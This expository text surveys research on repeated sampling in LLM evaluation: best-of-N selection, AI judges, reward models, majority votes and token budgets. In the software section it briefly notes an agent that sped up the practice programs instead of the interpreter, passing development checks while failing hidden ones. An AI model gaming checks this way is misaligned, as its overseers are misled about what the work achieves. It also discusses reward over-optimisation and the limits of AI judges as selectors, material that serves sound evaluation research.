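Many tasks, such as writing a report, are graded on a scale (say, 0 to 100) instead of pass or fail. For these tasks, the counterpart of the any-of-N score is the expected maximum, which is the average of the highest score among N attempts. Both are upper limits for best-of-N with a real selector.

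The expected maximum depends on both the average score and the spread between attempts at the same task. If a model's scores are uniformly distributed between a and b, the expected maximum of N attempts is a + (b − a)·N/(N + 1). Suppose one model always scores 60 and another's scores are uniformly distributed between 30 and 80, with an average of 55. The first model does better on average with one attempt, but the second has an expected maximum of about 63 with two attempts and 70 with four.

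*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind. Its benchmark has 149 tasks in which a model adapts a published laboratory procedure to a new experiment, and an AI grader marks the answer against weighted criteria. Each model made ten attempts per task. To estimate the expected maximum score for fewer attempts, the researchers repeatedly drew that number at random from the ten and averaged the highest score from each draw.

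GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.1% on one attempt and Kimi K3 45.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful. With ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached 62.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.5%. The researchers looked through the answers and found Sol's more consistent, while Kimi's included both weaker and more complete ones. Claude Opus 5 led throughout, with 59.2% on one attempt and 75.3% on ten.

Part of Kimi's spread came from formatting errors rather than biology. Kimi gave its answer in the wrong format in 4.2% of attempts and received zero for them, while Sol never made this error. Such zeros lower the average but rarely affect the highest of ten scores. Without them, Kimi's average would have been about 47.7%, slightly above Sol's. GLM 5.2, which had the highest share of wrongly formatted answers (12.1%), also gained the most from ten attempts.

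Grading errors can also inflate the maximum. If a grader is sometimes too generous, the highest of ten marks is more likely than a typical mark to include such an error. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it gave the same mark as the original grader on 81% of the criteria.

### Rankings that change with N

The same reversal can happen with pass-or-fail tasks. Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Cloning*, tested whether AI agents can plan the construction of a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. In 50 of the tasks, the agent receives a description of the plasmid and a list of available materials, and writes a laboratory protocol. A simulator carries out the steps, and the protocol passes only if it produces exactly the right plasmid. Eight systems made ten attempts at each of these tasks. The results for the five best were:

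| System | One attempt | Any-of-5 | Any-of-10 | Tasks solved all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 59.9% | 72% | 2 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 44.6% | 58% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 48.3% | 66% | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 15.6% | 42.5% | 60% | 2 of 50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.2% | 32.4% | 42% | 2 of 50 |

Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol with one attempt but lower with five and ten. Opus's 95 successful attempts came from 29 tasks, about 3.3 per solved task, while Sol's 82 came from 33 tasks, about 2.5 each. Opus solved fewer tasks but was more dependable on them, and it had the highest all-of-10 score. Astra had the highest any-of-10 score, with 36 tasks solved at least once, but it failed every attempt on 14 tasks.

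These results also show that the average success rate can be misleading. If each system were equally likely to solve every task, Astra would score 96% with ten attempts, Opus 88% and Sol 83%. The measured scores were lower by 24, 30 and 17 points. The shortfall was largest for Opus because its successes were the most concentrated on particular tasks.

Gemini 4 Argon and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same success rate with one attempt but were 18 points apart with ten. Refusals may explain some of this gap. Argon refused to answer in 104 of its 500 attempts, and a task that a model always refuses has a success rate of zero however many attempts are made.

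The order of Opus and Sol is still uncertain. With ten attempts, Sol solved only four more tasks than Opus, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, from 44% to 72% for Opus and from 52% to 78% for Sol. Opus could have come out ahead on a different set of 50 tasks. The difference in concentration is a plausible reason for the reversal, but 50 tasks are too few to establish that Sol generally gains more from repeated attempts.

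*LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal among models that generate video. Each model receives a picture of a laboratory bench and a written instruction, and has to produce a video of someone carrying out the procedure correctly. An AI judge scores the video against a checklist. Missing one critical requirement halves the score, and missing two reduces it to zero. In the main test, each model made one video for each of 204 tasks, and MiniMax H3 came first with 46.3 points, just ahead of Seedance 2.0 (45.1) and Wan 3.0 (44.4).

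The researchers then had these three models make two more videos for each of 40 tasks and counted only the highest-scoring of each model's three videos per task. MiniMax rose from 55.3 points to 57.8, Wan from 53.7 to 64.8 and Seedance from 52.8 to 66.8, which moved MiniMax from first place to last among the three.

Seedance's entire gain of 14 points came from eight of the 40 tasks, where its score rose by an average of 70 points. On the other 32, its first video was still the best or tied for best. MiniMax improved on only two tasks. Large jumps are common under this scoring rule because a second video that includes a missing step can raise a task's score from zero to a high value. Because so few tasks improved, the size of the reversal is uncertain. Fu and colleagues treat the order in their main results as valid only for a single video per task.

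## Picking one answer from many

The chance that best-of-N succeeds is the chance that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the chance that the selector submits a right attempt when there is one. More attempts raise the first chance, but they may leave the second unchanged or lower it.

### Recovery

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, places real selectors on a scale between a random pick and an oracle. Recovery is the share of the oracle's gain over a random pick that a selector captures:

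recovery = (selector's score − random score) / (oracle's score − random score)

In Landesberg's example, four answers to the same prompt have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74 and an oracle gets 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same mark leaves the choice to chance, so its recovery is 0%. A judge that always ties the top two and ranks them above the rest would average 0.80, a recovery of 37%. Recovery is negative if a selector does worse than chance.

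*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares several selectors on the same 32 attempts per problem, generated by a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers started with a perfect checker and then reversed some of its verdicts. The recovery figures below are calculated from the reported scores.

| Selector | Score | Recovery |
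|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 20.9% | 0% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% |
| Checker that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3% | 1% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% | 100% |

The perfect checker's score equals the any-of-32 score. Reversing one in ten of its verdicts lowers the score by 24 points.

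### Tests that accept wrong answers

The simplest way to select among attempts at a computer program is to run automated tests on each one, discard those that fail and submit one that passes. The tests can reject a correct program or accept an incorrect one.

Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and the tests accept a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability tp, and the tests accept it, right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the selector picks at random among the accepted attempts, and submits nothing when there are none, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that

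best-of-N score = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the tests accept at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts can therefore raise the score toward the first factor but not above it.

If each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of being right (p = 0.2), about 20 of 100 attempts will be right and 80 wrong. Tests that accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones will accept the 20 right answers and about 8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 71% chance of being right (20 out of 28). If p is 0.02, the same tests will accept about 2 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the chance that an accepted answer is right falls to 17%.

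| Attempts (N) | Any-of-N, p = 0.2 | Best-of-N, p = 0.2 | Any-of-N, p = 0.02 | Best-of-N, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 52% | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| 100 | >99% | 71% | 87% | 17% |

With four attempts, the tests work almost as well as an oracle. With 100 attempts at the harder task, at least one answer is usually right, but the selector submits a wrong one five times out of six. More attempts would not help here. If the tests accepted only 1% of wrong answers, however, the limit for the harder task would rise from 17% to 67%.

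Rejecting right answers does less damage. Tests that reject half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones still lead to a right answer, after about twice as many attempts. These mistakes matter most when N is small. In Iyengar's example from SWE-Bench Verified, an AI judge decided whether to accept an agent's repair. With one attempt per task, using the judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to submit instead.

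### The limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a cheap, weak model often can't match an expensive, strong one by making attempts until one passes the tests. If the weak model's passing answers are correct less often than the strong model's single attempts, the weak model will never catch up, even with unlimited computation.

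Stroebl and colleagues checked this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Other researchers had written much more thorough tests for both, so the team used the original tests to select programs and the extended tests to judge whether those programs were correct. On HumanEval they drew at least 200 attempts per problem from each model. The weaker the model, the more often a program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made. Most of the effect came from problems whose original tests were poor.

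Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result on HumanEval. Among wrong programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's mistakes are harder to detect, but 97% of its passing programs are right, compared with 85% for the weak model.

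Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm, for example by introducing a bug into a product. They scored a right submission as 1 and no submission as 0, and gave a wrong submission a penalty between 0 and 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when attempts were free. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the value of a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

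The two tasks in the table above show why there is an optimal number of attempts. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, an accepted answer is worth submitting only if it is right more than half the time. Accepted answers meet that threshold for the task with p = 0.2 but not for the one with p = 0.02. On a benchmark with both kinds of task, the first few attempts mostly produce accepted answers to the easier ones. Later attempts mainly add accepted answers to the hard tasks, and most of those are wrong.

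### Eight attempts at an engineering task

Engineers can often test on example cases, but their work also has to work in conditions they haven't seen. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this difference. Its 26 tasks include designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and training a small model to solve chess puzzles. An agent has between 4 and 18 hours and can test its work on the cases provided, but it is graded on hidden cases. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting solution and 100 to an estimate of the best attainable result.

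Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers could also grade the finished work on the provided cases, which gave every attempt a development score. Their selector submits the attempt with the highest development score. The selector needs no hidden information, so a user could apply it too.

| Field | Tasks | Random attempt | Chosen by development score | Oracle | Recovery |
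|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 5 | 26.2 | 36.6 | 40.7 | 71% |
| Machine learning | 5 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 39.7 | 71% |
| Scientific computing | 3 | 13.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 48% |
| Software engineering | 8 | 27.6 | 32.5 | 42.3 | 34% |
| All | 21 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 52% |

The selector captured between 52% and 57% of the possible gain for every number of attempts from two to eight. This share may be an underestimate, because the oracle's choices partly reflect luck on the hidden cases. When the researchers graded concrete building designs on 16 new buildings, the designs with the best development scores did slightly better than the oracle's choices.

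Recovery was lowest in software, where false positives were common. Of 896 software attempts, 134 passed every development check but scored zero on the hidden cases. In one attempt, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them.

Choosing by score on the provided cases worked well when those cases resembled the hidden ones. In the chess task, both sets of puzzles came from the same source, and recovery was 99%. Another task was to find a way to detect faults in machine bearings that would also work on unfamiliar machines. Every attempt had a perfect development score, so the selector had no basis for choosing between them, and recovery was 0%. Across the 21 tasks, the more the development scores overstated the hidden ones, the lower the recovery.

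In the main results table of *OWE-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 68.3 in the "best of eight" column, compared with an average of 54.6. The 68.3 is the oracle's result, so a user who ran eight attempts and chose by development score should expect only part of that gain.

### AI judges and similar answers

Reports and chat answers rarely come with tests, so developers often use an AI model as the selector. It can mark each answer separately or compare several at once, as GPT-5 did in GDPval's best-of-4 experiment. Developers commonly check the selector by measuring how well its marks agree with reference marks across a large set of answers, but Landesberg shows that this check can be misleading.

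The study covers 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. A GPT-5 judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated moderately with the reference scores (0.47). When used to pick one answer per prompt, the judge had a recovery of only 21%. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

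Most of the agreement between the judge's marks and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge can agree with the reference scores overall by marking answers to the first kind of prompt higher. But a selector chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different values, and gave two answers to the same prompt the same mark in 67% of comparisons.

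Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. One model's attempts at the same task tend to be similar, so a test with obviously bad answers is a poor guide to how well a judge would do in best-of-N sampling.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped in some conditions. On 7,000 pairs, it raised recovery from 21% with separate marks to 61%, though 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for tokens used, direct comparison did worse than separate marks. Recovery also depended on the judge, ranging from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2 on a sample of 500 prompts, so the 21% is not a general limit on AI judges. The reference scores are only estimates of quality.

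A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53% of wrong answers, compared with 51% for a single verdict. The judges disagreed more about wrong answers to the science questions of GPQA, where using nine verdicts instead of one raised the best-of-N score by 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

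### A model choosing among its own answers

The model that wrote the answers can also judge them, which avoids the need for a second model. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested this with the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Each model made eight attempts at a question, then read all eight and chose one. Mirzaei compared this choice with a majority vote on the same eight attempts, so only the selection method differed. The single-attempt scores come from a separate set of attempts.

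| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Model's own choice of eight | Majority vote on the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The two smaller models gained little or nothing from choosing among eight attempts, although the vote shows that the attempts contained useful information. Part of the problem was that the smallest model chose the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time.

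At 7 billion parameters, the differences between the model's choice and the vote were too small to distinguish from chance. The trend suggests that larger models choose better. But all three models are small by current standards, and Mirzaei used a single, simple prompt for the choice, so the results don't show how well a leading model chooses among its own answers.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

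A reward model learns from examples of better and worse answers to give each new answer a numerical score. The selector submits the attempt with the highest score. This training can produce a very good selector for a particular kind of task. In *Countdown*, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the learned selector in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) chose wrongly in 3.1% of cases with 32 attempts, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. These figures cover only puzzles with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

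A selector that works well on one subject may fail on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect selectors. On MATH-500, the answers with the highest Weaver score were right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that AI judges had accepted. On GPQA, the answers with the highest Weaver score were right only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge's verdict.

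Choosing the highest score also creates a risk that grows with N. A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, so it gives some unusual answers high scores even though they aren't good. For example, it might overrate a long, confident answer full of technical terms. If such answers are rare, one is unlikely to appear in four attempts but will probably appear in thousands, and the selector will submit it because it has the highest score. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

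Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a reward model scores every right answer above every ordinary wrong one. But one attempt in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above every right one. The selector succeeds if there is at least one right answer and none of these high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.799^N. The probability is 59% for four attempts, 97% for 20, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000, while the any-of-N score keeps rising towards 100%.

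Iyengar's analysis of this kind of selector also finds that, as N grows, the result depends only on how many of the answers at the very top of the score range are right. A reward model's average accuracy, even if excellent, is weak evidence of its accuracy on that small group.

A moderate-sized test can easily miss the problem. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examines 185 sets of scored answers. The median best-of-N score was within about 3 points of its highest value by ten attempts. However, the study also shows that a type of answer that appears once in about 680 attempts can change a best-of-64 score by more than 6 points if it outscores all the others. A tester has to draw well over a thousand answers to rule this out.

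### Majority votes

A majority vote needs no judge, but it works only for answers that can be identical, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two reports or programs are almost never identical, so voting doesn't work on them directly.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that with enough attempts a vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Their proof uses the law of large numbers to show that as N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the most probable answer gets the most votes.

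In the rent example, suppose the model gives the right total of $18,640 in 30% of attempts. In another 40% it leaves out the grace period and gives $18,940, and the rest are scattered over many different totals. A single attempt is right 30% of the time. A vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. The any-of-N score is above 99.9% with 20 attempts. If no single wrong total appeared in more than 10% of attempts, the vote would be right almost every time, with the model still right in 30% of attempts.

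Both cases occur on real benchmarks. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by Llama 3.2 1B at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote's score rose to 45% by about 64 attempts and then barely changed, while the any-of-256 score reached 88%. The vote's recovery was therefore about 30%. The model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts, so most of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with varying wrong answers.

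Voting has a higher limit on easier problems. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the limit was 87%, compared with 77% for a single attempt and nearly 100% for the any-of-N score.

### More right answers, the same score

A vote can also give more weight to attempts that a trained model scores highly. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested this on 441 hard geometry problems with numerical answers. A version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained on geometry made 16 attempts at each problem, and another version of the same model estimated how likely each attempt was to be right.

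A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time. With 16 attempts, a plain majority vote reached 33.6%, submitting the highest-scoring attempt reached 36.5%, and the weighted vote reached 38.0%. The any-of-16 score was 68.9%, up from 60.3% with eight attempts, but the weighted vote gained only about 0.1 points from the extra eight. Its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a single attempt that it achieved, therefore fell from roughly 38% to 31%.

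The additional successes were on problems where right answers are rare, and selectors do worst on these.

| Right answers among 16 attempts | Highest score chooses correctly | Weighted vote chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Two | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Three or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

If only one of 16 attempts is right, its answer is unlikely to win a vote, even a weighted one. Choosing the attempt with the highest score gives it a better chance, but one of the 15 wrong attempts usually scores higher. When several attempts reach the right answer, voting works better because it doesn't depend on a single score.

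The any-of-16 score may also overstate the model's ability at geometry, because it depends only on the final number. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning in 195 attempts that ended in the right number. It rated the reasoning sound in 12 and faulty in 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. However, the 195 attempts were not a random sample, and some of the objections concerned facts that the written description of the figure did not specify.

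### Where an exact checker exists

Formal proofs avoid most of these problems. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it accepts only valid proofs. In the formula for tests, f is then zero, and all accepted answers are right, however small p is. A model that proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of producing an accepted proof within 100 attempts and a 98% chance within 200. These are also its any-of-N scores, so a user can achieve those scores in practice.

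Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception for this reason. A checker may reject a valid proof, for instance because it runs out of time, but this usually just means more attempts are needed. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that it expresses the intended theorem.

Some programming tasks come close to this. In OWE-Bench, choosing by development score had a recovery of 100% on two tasks about speeding up calculations on graphics chips, one for language models and one for simulating seismic waves. The provided and hidden cases were of the same kind, and the fastest correct program on one set was also the fastest on the other. On the competitive programming problems of CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs and found that the public tests rarely accepted a wrong one. The main obstacle was that the models seldom wrote a correct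 program.

Tests don't have to be perfect if the number of attempts is small. Iyengar proves that accepting wrong answers lowers the best-of-N score by at most N × f, compared with tests that accept the same right answers and no wrong ones. If tests accept one wrong program in 1,000 (f = 0.001), the loss with ten attempts is at most one percentage point. With 1,000 attempts, the bound is 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss.

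## One long run or many short ones

A tester with a limit of ten million tokens per task could give the model one run of ten million tokens or ten fresh runs of one million each. Researchers call the first serial and the second parallel. The tester also has to decide whether a run ends with the model's first answer or continues so that the model can submit another. These tests can use the same number of tokens and still measure different abilities, because one long run favours a model that notices and repairs its mistakes, while ten short runs favour a model whose attempts differ enough for one of them to succeed.

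### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

In June 2026, researchers at the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of these arrangements. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions;
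- FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics problems;
- HealthBench, which grades answers to medical queries against criteria written by physicians;
- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems;
- Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark of technical computer tasks.

They added earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks. The data cover ten models on a collection of 71 short hacking tasks and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Token budgets ranged from 5 million per run for Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million for The Last Ones.

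On the five main benchmarks, each model ran five times on each task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the scaffold replied to every submission that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and stopped the run after a fully correct one. Otherwise the model could refine its answer or try another approach, up to 999 times. When a run's context grew beyond 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. An AI judge ended runs in which the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

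A run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even in the condition without feedback, where the model got no information about which submission was correct. For HealthBench, a run received the score of its highest-scoring submission.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares two kinds of gain, in percentage points averaged over the six models. The first comes from raising the token budget above the level that published tests commonly use, and the second comes from counting all of a run's submissions instead of only its first. The two overlap because later submissions also use tokens, so they can't be added together.

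| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 |
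| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 |

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Resubmitting still helped, probably because a few medical answers fit into that budget. The HealthBench columns use different units. The larger-budget column shows the gain in the benchmark's own points, while the resubmitting columns show the increase in the share of runs that scored above the median of 0.38.

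AISI's blog post about the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a much larger gain on software tasks, about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. That figure combines Terminal-Bench 2 with SWE-Bench Pro, but the gains differ mainly because they are measured from different starting budgets. The paper measures the gain on Terminal-Bench 2 from 7.3 million tokens, so the budget grows by about a third instead of tenfold.

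The choice of 7.3 million tokens as the baseline is debatable. Terminal-Bench 2 limits time rather than tokens, and its task limits range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own runs had used 0.9 million tokens by the shortest limit and 7.3 million by the longest, and they measured the gain from the higher figure. But the median limit is 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks is probably closer to 0.9 million. The gain of 1.3 points therefore understates how much a typical public test of Terminal-Bench 2 misses.

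### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots the score against the token budget, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound. The curves were still rising at that point for all six models on Terminal-Bench 2 and all ten on the short hacking tasks. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

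A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens grew roughly as a power of that time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's post also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these figures imply faster growth than the fitted exponent does. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

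Token budgets also affect estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the short hacking tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimate for one recent model rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to an earlier AISI post, the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, so the estimate extends beyond the tasks tested. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, which makes it hard to find their limits.

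Newer models benefit more from large token budgets, so progress looks faster when models are tested with larger budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line for the time horizon is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports that the time horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

Even large budgets don't always show where performance levels off. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau as budgets increased. In the later data on The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the largest budget. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

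### What feedback on correctness adds

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first submissions were correct, judging by the reported gains. Counting later submissions raised the success rate to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. Without feedback, the model often settles on one answer, and 98% of these runs ended because it kept repeating itself. McFadyen and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could solve by trying every option.

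SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark on which feedback clearly improved the final success rate. The differences on the remaining three could be due to chance.

Such feedback is realistic where tests or a proof checker can supply it. On Humanity's Last Exam it has to come from an answer key, so the 50% reflects the model's performance with that help.

An earlier study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, gave even more help by having a critic with access to the correct answer comment on each failed attempt without revealing the answer. All nine models improved substantially with perfect checking or strong feedback of this kind. The study's "best-of-n" score is really an any-of-N score.

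Revision without outside feedback is much less reliable. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash criticise and revise its own answers to 60 mathematics problems. The number of correct answers rose from 46 to 48. When the model instead wrote three separate answers for each problem and chose one, it got 52 right. Both methods had the same maximum budget, four times that of a single answer, but writing separate answers used almost twice as much of it as revision did.

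As an agent operating apps, the same model completed 55 of 160 tasks when it reviewed its own progress every two steps, and 78 when it did not.

### When only one submission counts

A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose a share p of first answers is correct, and revision corrects a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones. As Yang and colleagues show, the success rate then changes by

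(1 − p) × r − p × d.

For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right at first, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, it gains 8 tasks and loses 6, so its final answers are right on 62. McFadyen and colleagues' rule would count 68, because the model submitted a right answer at some point on that many tasks. If the model starts with 80 right answers, the same rates leave it with 76 right final answers, but its score under that rule rises to 84.

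McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the no-feedback runs by counting only the first submission or only the last. Scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The paper reports that scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct solutions. This can only apply to the last submission, since counting later submissions raised the score there by 12.7 points over the first. In a small pilot, an AI selector recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

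The scoring rule also means that the study's capability curves can never fall, because a run that contains a correct submission counts as solved at every larger budget, even if the model later changes its answer. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, made agents keep working up to a set context length and then graded the result. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because agents lost correct answers they had found earlier. However, their models date from 2025, and their main method did not summarise earlier work to save space, so current agents may cope better with long runs.

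### One run or ten on the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their existing runs to compare one run that could use the whole budget with ten parallel runs that could each use a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any submission in any of the ten runs was correct.

| Benchmark | One run | Any of ten shorter runs | Gain | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
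| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

Separate runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to answer a question. A tenth of the token budget is enough for a complete answer, and a fresh start frees the model from an idea it keeps repeating. The other three benchmarks have a persistent environment, in which files and programs stay as the model leaves them. An agent repairing software has to find the relevant code, run it and work out what is wrong. With ten separate runs, the agent has to do this work ten times, and each run may reach its limit before the repair is finished.

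Differences in token use also help explain the large gains, because the comparison equalises only the maximum budget. Nearly all unsuccessful runs on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model repeated its answer, usually before the budget ran out, so ten such runs together can use far more tokens than one.

Grading errors may add to the gain on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues found that the AI judge was too generous about as often as it was too strict, and they argue that these errors cancel out on average. But generous errors can inflate an any-of-10 score, just as they inflate an expected maximum. This is not a serious concern on Humanity's Last Exam, because the judge accepted only one of the 2,186 wrong submissions that the researchers checked.

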